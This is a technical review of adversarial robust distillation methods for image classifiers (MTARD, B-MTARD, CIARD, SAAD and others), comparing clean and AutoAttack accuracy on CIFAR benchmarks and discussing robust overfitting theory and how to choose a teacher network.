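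*CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares MTARD with RSLAD under a range of attacks. The table shows the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack row comes from the paper's supplement.

| Test | RSLAD (one teacher) | MTARD (two teachers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.99% | 87.36% | +3.37 |
| Square Attack, 100 queries | 72.47% | 78.58% | +6.11 |
| FGSM | 60.41% | 61.20% | +0.79 |
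| PGD-20 | 53.94% | 50.83% | −3.11 |
| C&W | 52.67% | 48.57% | −4.10 |
| AutoAttack | 50.98% | 46.18% | −4.80 |

In tests with weak attacks, the second teacher seems to improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A weak attack leaves most images correctly classified, so a student with higher clean accuracy also has higher accuracy under the attack. Under strong attacks, MTARD loses robustness, and under AutoAttack the loss is larger than its gain on clean images. The tradeoff is worse for the smaller MobileNetV2, which has 6.1 points more clean accuracy than with RSLAD but 9.2 points less under AutoAttack.

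Zhao and colleagues judged students by the average of clean and robust accuracy, and used the same average to choose which checkpoint to report. On that measure, MTARD beats RSLAD under FGSM and, very narrowly, under PGD, but loses under C&W and AutoAttack. Because clean accuracy makes up half the average, an ordinary ResNet18 with no robustness still scores 47%.

### Matching the teachers' entropies

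The two teachers can set targets that are hard to match together. Suppose the clean teacher gives the cat photograph its usual logits of 8, 4 and 1 for cat, dog and truck, while the robust teacher gives the attacked version probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. To match both, the student's lead for cat over dog has to fall from 4 logits to 0.9 within a distance of 8/255, and such a rapid change near an image helps an attacker.

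Softening the clean teacher's label reduces the conflict. At T = 5 the label becomes 59% cat, 26% dog and 15% truck, almost the same as the robust teacher's. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.10 to 0.94, matching the robust teacher's.

B-MTARD, the extended version by Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, makes this adjustment automatically. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, give the rule as follows, where H is the entropy:

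```
τ_c ← τ_c − 0.001 · sign( H(t_c(x))  − H(s(x))  )
τ_r ← τ_r − 0.001 · sign( H(t_r(x')) − H(s(x')) )
```

B-MTARD lowers a teacher's temperature by 0.001 if the teacher's output is more spread out than the student's on the same images, and raises it by 0.001 if the output is less spread out. This moves each teacher's entropy toward the student's, so the two teachers' entropies approach each other to the extent that the student is about equally sure of clean and attacked images. B-MTARD also keeps MTARD's rule for the loss weights, which balances how fast the student learns from each teacher, while the temperature rule balances how much information each teacher's labels contain.

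In tests by Lu and colleagues, a ResNet18 student trained with B-MTARD reached 88.20% accuracy on clean images and 47.44% under AutoAttack, both higher than with MTARD. On MobileNetV2, B-MTARD scored 3.6 points higher than MTARD under AutoAttack and only 0.2 lower on clean images, which fits the idea that conflicting targets hurt small networks most. Both B-MTARD students were still less robust than RSLAD's, by 3.5 points on ResNet18 and 5.7 on MobileNetV2.

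### CIARD and the retrained teacher

Lu and colleagues name two faults of the two-teacher design. The first is that the teachers give the student conflicting guidance. As evidence, they report that on MobileNetV2, B-MTARD scored 0.95 points higher than MTARD under FGSM but 0.17 points lower on clean images. This evidence is weak because 0.17 points is only 17 test images, but the conflict is plausible for the reason given above.

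The robust teacher also becomes less accurate on the adversarial images that the student generates as training progresses. Zhu and colleagues had already found this with a single teacher.

CIARD has a remedy for each. Against the conflict, it adds a push term to the MTARD loss:

```
Loss = w_c · KL( t_c(x), s(x) ) + w_r · KL( t_r(x'), s(x') ) − λ · KL( s(x') ‖ t_c(x') )
```

The last term, the push term, applies only to attacked images that the clean teacher misclassifies, and it uses a temperature of 4. If the clean teacher classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, the student's loss is lower when its prediction differs from the teacher's. Lu and colleagues describe this as separating clean knowledge from robust knowledge. But in MTARD the clean teacher never labels attacked images, so the push term does not remove the conflict between the two targets. It probably acts more like an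 extra penalty on the most likely wrong class.

For the second fault, CIARD retrains the robust teacher. The teacher stays frozen for 50 epochs. For the remaining 250, each update also trains it to give the correct hard label on the images that attack the student:

```
Teacher's loss = CE( y, t_r(x') )
```

An ablation with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 separates the two remedies.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
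|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 87.76% | 53.84% |
| Retrained teacher | 88.63% | 54.03% |
| Retrained teacher and push term | 88.86% | 54.54% |

Retraining improved robustness, which it was meant to protect, by only 0.19 points and accuracy on clean images by 0.87. One possible reason is that hard labels lead the robust teacher to make more confident predictions on attacked images. Its targets would then be closer to the clean teacher's, so the two sets of targets would conflict less when training the student.

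On one graphics card, retraining lengthens an epoch from 111 to 141 seconds, which adds about two hours to a nine-hour run. The added time depends mostly on the size of the teacher. The teacher's learning rate is 0.00001 in the main paper but 0.01 in the supplement's algorithm, so anyone repeating the experiment will have to work out which to use.

The clean teacher in CIARD is frozen throughout training, so its robustness cannot change, although the paper claims that it increases. The teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples rises because those examples become less effective at fooling it.

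CIARD performs best of the three two-teacher methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. With ResNet18, it reached 88.87% clean accuracy and 48.88% robust accuracy. With MobileNetV2, it reached 88.90% clean and 46.31% robust. On CIFAR-100, it loses its advantage over B-MTARD. With ResNet18, its clean accuracy was 0.65 points higher than B-MTARD's, but its accuracy under the C&W attack was 1.02 points lower.

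### Two teachers with an information bottleneck

In July 2026, Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher to a different kind of robust distillation. An information bottleneck trains a network's internal features Z to keep what they need to predict the label Y and to discard the rest of the input X:

```
maximise  I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z)
```

The symbol I denotes mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. It is hard to compute in a deep network, so the earlier method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD), replaces the first part with matching a robust teacher's soft labels and the second part with matching the teacher's internal features on attacked images. A learned table of weights, called attention, determines which teacher layer each student layer should match.

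Takahashi and colleagues tested two extensions. In Double Distillation, the clean teacher supplies only soft labels for clean images. In Joint Distillation, the student also matches the clean teacher's features on those images. Both methods give adversarial images 90% of the weight in the soft-label part of the loss.

With a ResNet18 student on CIFAR-10, IBD reached 83.25% accuracy on clean images and 51.81% under AutoAttack. In the same training setup, Joint Distillation reached 84.02% and 51.89%, but the AutoAttack gain amounts to only eight test images. In another setup, which suited IBD better, Joint Distillation scored 0.76 points higher than IBD on clean images and 0.39 points lower under AutoAttack. Joint Distillation takes about one and a half times as long to train as IBD, which needed 260 minutes.

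When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's two balancing rules to Joint Distillation, the automatic balance shifted the student towards the clean teacher, and robustness fell by more than clean accuracy rose. Clean accuracy increased from 84.02% to 86.77%, while accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 51.89% to 47.14%. Accuracy under FGSM stayed at 60.86%, so a test with that attack alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

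### When a clean teacher helps

Earlier results on clean teachers conflict. RSLAD lost almost nine points of robustness when its labels came from an ordinary network, while LTD used such labels and gained robustness. Zhou and Pei (2025) try to reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, using a model in which each class has two features.

Suppose 60% of cat photographs show both ears and whiskers, 20% show only ears and 20% only whiskers. A network that has learned to recognize ears can classify 80% of the photographs. Ordinary training goes on to learn whiskers, because this reduces the error on the last 20% without increasing it on the rest. In adversarial training, learning whiskers can greatly increase the error on the other photographs, because a newly learned feature is easy to attack at first, and an attacker can exploit it even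 in photographs that the network classified well by their ears.

With Zhou and Pei's example values, their formula shows that learning the second feature lowers the probability of the correct class from 52% to 21% for attacked images with both features, and raises it from 0% to 20% for images with only the second feature. Averaged over the whole class, the probability falls by about 15 points, so training does not favor learning the feature. (Their own calculation has an error in one exponent, but the sign of the change is the same.) The robust network then fails on clean photographs that show only whiskers, which would explain part of its loss of clean accuracy.

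A clean teacher has learned both features, so its labels can guide the student to the missing one. But the student needs enough capacity to learn the feature and make it robust. Zhou and Pei tested this by giving five existing methods a clean teacher and running each on a large and a small network. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under PGD:

| Method, with a clean teacher | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, robust | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, robust |
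|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% | 58.80% | 80.85% | 50.80% |

All five methods made the large network more robust and the small one less robust. The comparison has no AutoAttack results, and ARD and RSLAD use the clean teacher's labels as targets for attacked images, which MTARD avoids. Still, smaller students also lost more robustness in the experiments with two teachers. Under AutoAttack, a 1-million-parameter student trained with Joint Distillation was 0.74 points less robust than the same student trained with IBD, while a 21-million-parameter student was only 0.16 points less robust and gained 1.15 points of clean accuracy. With MTARD and CIARD, MobileNetV2 lost about twice as much robustness as ResNet18.

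For small students, Zhou and Pei suggest making the clean teacher easier to follow. Their method, CKTAT, starts the student from the clean teacher's weights and softens the teacher's labels to T = 5:

```
Loss = KL( t_c(x) at T = 5, s(x') ) + β · KL( s(x), s(x') )
```

The method uses no robust teacher. Softening the labels by raising the temperature T from 1 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 81.64% to 83.45% and accuracy under PGD from 53.40% to 56.81%. Without the clean starting weights, the student reached 82.50% clean accuracy and 55.72% under PGD. Raising the weight β from 0 to 6 made the student more robust but less accurate on clean images.

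### What the extra clean accuracy costs

The table lists clean and AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet18 students on CIFAR-10. Rows from the same study are the safest to compare. The harmonic mean, which Takahashi and colleagues prefer to the plain average, falls sharply when either accuracy is low.

| Study | Method | Teachers | Clean | AutoAttack | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
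| Lu and colleagues | RSLAD | Robust | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | MTARD | Both | 87.36% | 46.18% | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | B-MTARD | Both | 88.20% | 47.44% | 67.8 | 61.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | CIARD | Both | 88.87% | 48.88% | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | IBD, best setup | Robust | 83.62% | 51.78% | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Joint Distillation | Both | 84.02% | 51.89% | 68.0 | 64.2 |
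| Takahashi and colleagues | B-MTARD | Both | 89.52% | 45.12% | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Zhou and Pei | TRADES | None | 82.40% | 48.72% | 65.6 | 61.2 |
| Zhou and Pei | CKTAT, β = 0 | Clean | 86.54% | 50.01% | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| Zhou and Pei | CKTAT, β = 6 | Clean | 83.45% | 51.87% | 67.7 | 64.0 |

Two teachers do not remove the trade-off. Every method that gained more than a point of clean accuracy over its single robust teacher baseline lost robustness under AutoAttack. Only Joint Distillation improved on its baseline in both columns, by 0.40 and 0.11 points, which is too little to count for much without repeated runs. The choice of measure also decides the winner: CIARD beats RSLAD on the plain average and loses to it on the harmonic mean. (Takahashi and colleagues' table credits RSLAD with ARD's harmonic mean by mistake. With the correct figure, Joint Distillation's lead over it shrinks from 1.25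 points to about 0.5.)

Later methods lose less robustness for the clean accuracy they gain, however. For each point gained over RSLAD, MTARD lost 1.4 points under AutoAttack, B-MTARD 0.8 and CIARD 0.4. CIARD is more accurate than both of its predecessors on clean images and under AutoAttack, so it does more than trade one accuracy for the other. The trade-off remains within CIARD, where raising the push weight λ from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers clean accuracy from 89.06% to 88.60% and raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.48% to 49.25%.

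Two teachers also look much better than the older method of raising clean accuracy by adding hard labels. When Goldblum and colleagues gave hard labels a 30% weight in ARD, a MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES WideResNet reached 90.57% clean accuracy but only 25.18% under PGD-20. CIARD's MobileNetV2 reached 89.51% clean accuracy and 47.67% under PGD-20. But the training schedules differ, and Goldblum and colleagues' loss has no separate robust target designed to go with the hard labels. A fairer test would replace CIARD's clean teacher with the correct hard labels, keep everything else the same, and tune the weights until the student reached the same clean accuracy. Lu and colleagues do not report that test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the clean teacher's soft labels and how much from having a separate loss for clean images.

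## Strong teachers that produce weak students

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Few of the CIFAR-10 teachers described so far had more than 58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, includes much more robust networks. Lee and Chung used RSLAD to distil one with 73.71% accuracy into a ResNet18, which reached 44.07%. A ResNet18 that they trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%. The best RSLAD student reached 52.21% with a teacher that had only 56.94%.

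### Robust saturation and the size of the teacher

Zi and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in 2021 when they distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet18. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose with teacher size up to the WideResNet-34-10, about four times the student's size, and then fell for the WideResNet-34-20 and the WideResNet-70-16. They called this robust saturation, suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from, and recommended a moderately large teacher.

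However, their experiment changed the training recipe along with the teacher's size. They trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but took the two largest from another research group. The drop begins where the recipe changes, so size may not be the cause.

Lee and Chung tested 15 RobustBench teachers with 11 to 366 million parameters. They distilled each into a ResNet18 with six methods: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD, AKD, and IGDM, which is AdaAD plus Lee, Cho and Kim's loss for matching differences between outputs. The table shows ten of the teachers, labelled by first author. Accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the average accuracy of the six students.

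| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's accuracy | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (Sehwag) | 11 | 55.54% | 45.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Dai) | 36 | 61.55% | 41.81% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 36 | 63.38% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Cui) | 36 | 67.73% | 48.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 36 | 59.53% | 48.50% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen) | 46 | 56.94% | 51.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 267 | 70.69% | 46.40% |
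| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 267 | 65.87% | 48.18% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 267 | 64.20% | 50.20% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 366 | 73.71% | 43.17% |

Four teachers with the same architecture produced students that differed by almost seven points. A teacher the same size as the student did worse than one 24 times larger, but across all 15 teachers, parameter count barely correlates with the students' average accuracy (0.06). The teacher's own robustness is no better a guide, with a correlation of −0.33. Five teachers produced students that were, on average, less robust than a ResNet18 trained with TRADES alone.

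### Attacks that move the teacher

Lee and Chung looked instead at how the teacher responds to attacks on the student. They attack each training image twice, once against the student (δ_S) and once against the teacher (δ_T). The student's attack counts as transferable if

```
KL( t(x + δ_S) ‖ t(x) )  ≥  KL( t(x + δ_S) ‖ t(x + δ_T) )
```

where t is the teacher's probability vector. In words, the attack on the student must bring the teacher's output closer to where the teacher's own attack would bring it than to where it started.

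Suppose a teacher gives a clean photograph a 95% probability of "cat" and 5% of "dog", and an attack on the teacher lowers "cat" to 55%. If an attack on the student lowers the teacher's "cat" probability to 75%, the teacher's output diverges by 0.23 from its clean output and by 0.09 from its output under the first attack, and the attack on the student is transferable. If that attack lowers "cat" only to 90%, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.29, and the attack is not transferable.

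A transferable attack does not have to fool the teacher, which still gives "cat" a probability of 75%. Bartoldson's network and Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 correctly classified about 99% of the training images that Lee and Chung had altered to fool the student. The attacks reduce some teachers' confidence more than others'. With RSLAD, the share of attacks that were transferable was 98% for the Chen teacher and 15% for Gowal's WideResNet-28-10. Across the 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of 0.94 with the students' average accuracy.

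Lee and Chung call the lack of transferable attacks the main cause of failure. This is hard to accept for ARD and RSLAD, which give the teacher only clean images during distillation. Because the teacher's response to an attacked image cannot affect the student, the share of attacks that transfer must be a proxy for something else, most likely the teacher's general confidence.

The share also depends on the student. When Lee and Chung changed the distillation method but kept Bartoldson's network as the teacher, the share rose from 20% to 33%. An overfitted student has weaknesses that its teacher lacks, so overfitting may partly explain a low share.

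In a more direct test, Lee and Chung trained a student for 90 epochs using RSLAD with Bartoldson's network as the teacher, then divided the training set by transferability and continued on one part only. Continuing on the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 and 44.42% for the full set. Using about a tenth of the images therefore worked nearly as well as using all of them, but it did not make the student more robust.

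### Confident labels and adversarial variance

The students of poor teachers suffered from robust overfitting. To explain why, Lee and Chung extended a standard result in statistics to images under attack. It splits a network's expected test loss into three parts:

- **Noise** comes from labels that are ambiguous in themselves.
- **Bias** is the error of the average student, if one could train many students on different samples of data.
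- **Adversarial variance** measures how much individual students differ from that average under attack.

To estimate the variance, they divided the training set at random into two halves and distilled one student on each. They attacked each student on the same test image and compared the resulting outputs, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, with their geometric mean ȳ, rescaled to add up to 1:

```
variance = ½ · [ KL(ȳ ‖ ŷ₁) + KL(ȳ ‖ ŷ₂) ]
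```

If one student gives "cat" 90% under attack and the other 50%, ȳ is 75% and the variance is 0.11. If they give 72% and 68%, the variance is only 0.001. Lee and Chung averaged the variance over test images and over two random divisions. Using up to five parts instead of two raised every estimate but never changed the teachers' ranking.

These are the results for four teachers with RSLAD. The fourth column is the drop in the student's PGD-20 accuracy between its best epoch and its last.

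| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Late fall, points | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15% |

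The two poor teachers had nearly total confidence in their predictions on most images that Lee and Chung had altered to fool the student, while the two good ones often had low confidence. Chen and Lee trained the Chen teacher on softened labels, using LTD, which probably explains its lower confidence.

The most convincing evidence that a teacher's confidence weakens its student comes from an experiment with a single teacher. Lee and Chung mixed the correct hard label into the outputs of Rebuffi's network in increasing proportions. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily with the proportion, although nothing else about the teacher changed.

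The result fits an older account of robust overfitting in training without a teacher. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributed this overfitting to excessive memorisation of hard labels, and noted that it starts shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. A teacher that is 99.9% sure of the correct class in effect supplies a hard label, so its student overfits much as it would without a teacher.

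### SAAD

Lee and Chung's remedy, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), gives less weight to images on which the teacher is confident. Any distillation loss L can be used:

```
Loss = average over images of  H( t(x') ) · L(x')
```

Here x' is the attacked image and H is the entropy of the teacher's output. With ten classes, an output of 60% for one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 1.55. If the top class gets 99.9% instead, the entropy is 0.01, so the image counts about 150 times less.

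They chose entropy because measuring transferability directly would require a separate attack on the teacher. They also prove that the left side of the transferability condition exceeds the right by at least H + log m, where m is the smallest probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. They concede that this bound is of little use for overconfident teachers, but it can never establish that any attack is transferable, because with C classes H is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so H + log m is never above zero. The case for entropy is therefore empirical. In a test with Gowal's WideResNet-28-10, a randomly chosen transferable image had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

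The full method adds the weights to IGDM. It also averages the student's parameters from epoch 95 onwards and replaces the teacher with a linear approximation during the attack. The approximation makes training about four times faster than AdaAD, though still nearly four times slower than ARD. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset, teacher and student | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
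|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson to ResNet18 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal to ResNet18 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson to MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal to MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang to ResNet18 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| TinyImageNet, Wang to PreActResNet18 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

With SAAD, training with a strong but confident teacher becomes better than training without one. When Bartoldson's network was the teacher, PGD-20 accuracy fell by 0.93 points late in training with SAAD, compared with 5.44 points with RSLAD, and the adversarial variance was half as large. SAAD students also did better under attacks that use no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. After 5,000 queries of Square Attack, the student trained with SAAD from Gowal's WideResNet-28-10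 had 58.61% accuracy, compared with 52.01% for the student trained with IGDM.

Much of the improvement comes from averaging the parameters. When Lee and Chung added averaging to IGDM with the Gowal teacher, accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. SAAD beats plain IGDM by 5.6 points, so averaging accounts for 3.4 of them, and the entropy weights and the approximation together account for the other 2.2 or so.

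Choosing a different teacher helps more than SAAD does. With the Chen WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, IGDM produced a student that scored 53.45%, three points above SAAD with the strongest teacher. With another Chen network as teacher, which already transferred well, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%. Lee and Chung present SAAD as a safe default for people who cannot choose their teacher or do not know whether it will transfer.

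A variant, SAAD-C, is meant to recover clean accuracy by adding a clean-image term that counts most where the teacher is confident under attack. With Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 and a weight of 0.2 on this term, clean accuracy rose from 83.69% to 86.39% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.35% to 49.72%. AutoAttack accuracy was sensitive to this weight, dropping to 42.65% at 0.3.

### Images that a student never learns robustly

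SAAD treats confident labels as harmful without explaining what goes wrong on the images concerned. In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung propose that the damage comes from a fixed group of training images that the student cannot learn robustly. They identified the group separately for each student architecture:

1. Train 60 networks of that architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. The methods were adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers.
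2. Keep each network as it was at its peak robust test accuracy, before robust overfitting sets in.
3. Attack all 50,000 training images against each network with ten steps of PGD.
4. Call an image learnable if all 60 networks classify it correctly under attack, and robustly unlearnable if none does.

| Architecture | Unlearnable | Share of training set | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
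| ResNet18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

These counts are for a budget of 8/255 and grow with the budget. Larger networks classify most of these images correctly, so the images are not simply mislabelled or corrupt. Lee and Chung conclude that classifying them depends on robust features that small networks cannot represent.

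The evidence for that is less direct than it looks. These are training images, and a larger network can memorise more of them even by its best epoch, so some of the decrease may reflect memorisation. The number of learnable images does not rise with size, as one might expect if larger networks simply had access to more robust features. (The last row also needs checking. The paper's CIFAR-100 table has exactly the same two totals for WideResNet-34-10, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend holds without it.)

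A test with random labels supports the claim that small networks merely memorise these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet18 adversarially. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on those images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, test performance was much worse. The correct labels of the unlearnable images had evidently taught the network little that helped it on new images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them.

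Lee and Chung then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share rose, robust overfitting worsened in adversarial training and in distillation from Gowal's WideResNet-28-10. With the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. That student's robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that it did not fit the unlearnable images.

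Robust overfitting makes a network more vulnerable to attack, but the network can still classify most clean images correctly. Adversarially trained ResNet18s correctly classified 10.2% of test images under PGD-20 at the best epoch but not at the last, and 3.3% at the last but not at the best. Without an attack, the final networks still classified more than 95% of that 10.2% correctly. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that a theory has to explain this combination of good clean accuracy and poor robust accuracy, and Lee and Chung build on its approach.

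### The pull of a confident label

The theory uses two classes of simple images, each made up of several patches of d numbers. One patch carries a signal of strength α, and the others contain random noise of size σ_n. The signal is a feature u in learnable images and a different feature v in unlearnable ones. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay at right angles to v, so it cannot detect v.

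Let f be the student's output, with positive values favouring the correct class, and let σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f) be the probability it gives that class. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient of the distillation loss L is once again the student's probability minus the target:

```
dL/df = σ(f) − p
```

An unlearnable image contains nothing that the student can use, so f starts near 0 and σ(f) near 0.5. The gradient then depends only on the teacher:

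| Teacher's probability for the correct class | Gradient at f = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.999 | −0.499 |
| 1 (hard label) | −0.5 |

When the teacher outputs 0.5, the gradient is zero at f = 0 and pushes f back if it drifts away. When the teacher outputs 0.999, the gradient pushes f upwards almost as strongly as a hard label does, until f reaches 6.9. Since the student cannot see v, it can raise f only by memorising the noise patches of that particular image.

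Memorisation takes time, which explains why robust accuracy first rises and then falls. The feature u appears in nearly every training image, so all of them strengthen the student's response to it. A given noise patch appears in only one of the N images. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of training steps needed is

```
to learn u:              1 / ( η · α³ · σ₀ )
to memorise the noise:   N / ( η · σ₀ · σ_n³ · d^(3/2) )
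```

where η is the learning rate and σ₀ the size of the initial weights. The second time is longer if N·α³ is greater than σ_n³·d^(3/2), and the theory assumes a signal strong enough for that.

Theorem 4.7 covers adversarial training without a teacher, and Theorem 4.8 covers distillation. Both concern the student's error under attack on new images that contain u, the feature the student can learn.

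| Theorem | Training | Unlearnable images | Response to noise | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | Hard labels | None | Stays at its initial size | Approaches 0 |
| 4.7 | Hard labels | A few | Student memorises at least one image's noise | At least about 50% |
| 4.8 | Teacher with p = 0.5 on unlearnable images | A few | Stays at its initial size | Approaches 0 |
| 4.8 | Teacher confident on unlearnable images | A few | Student memorises at least one image's noise | At least about 50% |

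The student learns u in all four cases, and both teachers are confident on the learnable images. The confident teacher can use both u and v, so it is no worse a network than the cautious one. It fails only because its student cannot learn to use v. The guarantee for the cautious teacher holds for a limited time, but that limit comes after the point at which the other students memorise noise.

It may be surprising that memorising a single training image can ruin a student's answers on new ones. The reason is close to the linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. Suppose a unit has memorised a noise patch so that it responds to it with a value of 1. The smallest weights that do this are the patch itself divided by its squared length, which is about σ_n²·d. An attacker who moves each of the d numbers in a patch of some other image by ε can then change the unit's response by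 about

```
ε · (0.8 · σ_n · d) / (σ_n² · d)  =  0.8 · ε / σ_n
```

The dimension d cancels out. The theory assumes that ε is many times larger than σ_n, so the attacker can produce a much bigger response than memorising the image required and override the signal with it.

### What the theory leaves out

Some of the assumptions are far from real training. The number of values in a patch, d, must be at least about N², where N is the number of training images, and the number of unlearnable images can be at most about log d. Ignoring constants, 50,000 training images would require patches of at least 2.5 billion values, and at that size at most about 22 images could be unlearnable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the ResNet18 had 5,217 unlearnable images.

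Lee and Chung's simulation offers some reassurance, because its results matched the theorems' predictions even though its setup, 200 images with patches of 100 numbers, does not satisfy the condition on d. Robust training accuracy reached 100% and robust test accuracy collapsed with hard labels and with the confident teacher, but not with the cautious one.

The attack used in training is also simplified. It can alter only the patch with the signal, a restriction that comes from *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. The attacker at test time can alter every patch, so the student never trains against the attack that defeats it. A real PGD attack would also exploit the memorised noise during training and so discourage the student from relying on it. The restriction therefore probably makes failure easier to prove, although Lee and Chung argue that failure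 in such an idealised setting shows how fundamental the problem is.

The theory also attributes the teacher's confidence to a feature that the student's architecture cannot represent, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because distillation has also failed when teacher and student had the same architecture. In the SAAD experiments, ResNet18 students of a ResNet18 teacher averaged 45.37%, below TRADES without a teacher. In another case, self-distillation from a network saved at its last epoch made robust overfitting worse. The first teacher had learned from generated images as well as the usual training set, and the second had presumably memorised its training images. Extra data and memorisation can each make a teacher confident where its student has nothing robust to learn from, and the gradient σ(f) − p is the same whatever the source of the confidence. The mechanism may therefore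 apply even when the student does not lack capacity.

The theory also doesn't explain why some robust networks are so much more confident than others. Lee and Chung list this as an open question in the SAAD paper.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If a teacher's confidence on unlearnable images weakens its student, it should do so with any distillation method. Lee and Chung tested five methods on CIFAR-10 with two teachers. The Gowal WideResNet-70-16 had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-20 had 57.71% accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, these entropies correspond to a probability of about 99.3% for the top class with the first teacher and about 46% with the second.

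| Method | AutoAttack, low-entropy teacher | AutoAttack, high-entropy teacher | Late fall, low | Late fall, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The late fall is again the drop in PGD-20 accuracy, in points, from the best epoch to the last. Replacing the teacher gained ten points on average, almost twice the difference between the best and worst methods with the low-entropy teacher.

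Robust overfitting accounts for a little more than half of the gap. At the end of training, the students' average PGD-20 accuracy was 42.46% with one teacher and 54.97% with the other. Adding back the accuracy lost late in training gives best-epoch averages of about 49.7% and 55.5%. Late memorisation does not explain the remaining difference of almost six points. The two teachers also differ in size and training data, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

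Lee and Chung turn the idea into a rule for choosing a teacher before distilling anything, the Unlearnable-Entropy Criterion:

1. Train one network adversarially without a teacher and keep it at its best epoch.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack. These stand in for the unlearnable set, so there is no need to train 60 networks.
3. Show the attacked images to each candidate teacher and average the entropy of its outputs.
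4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

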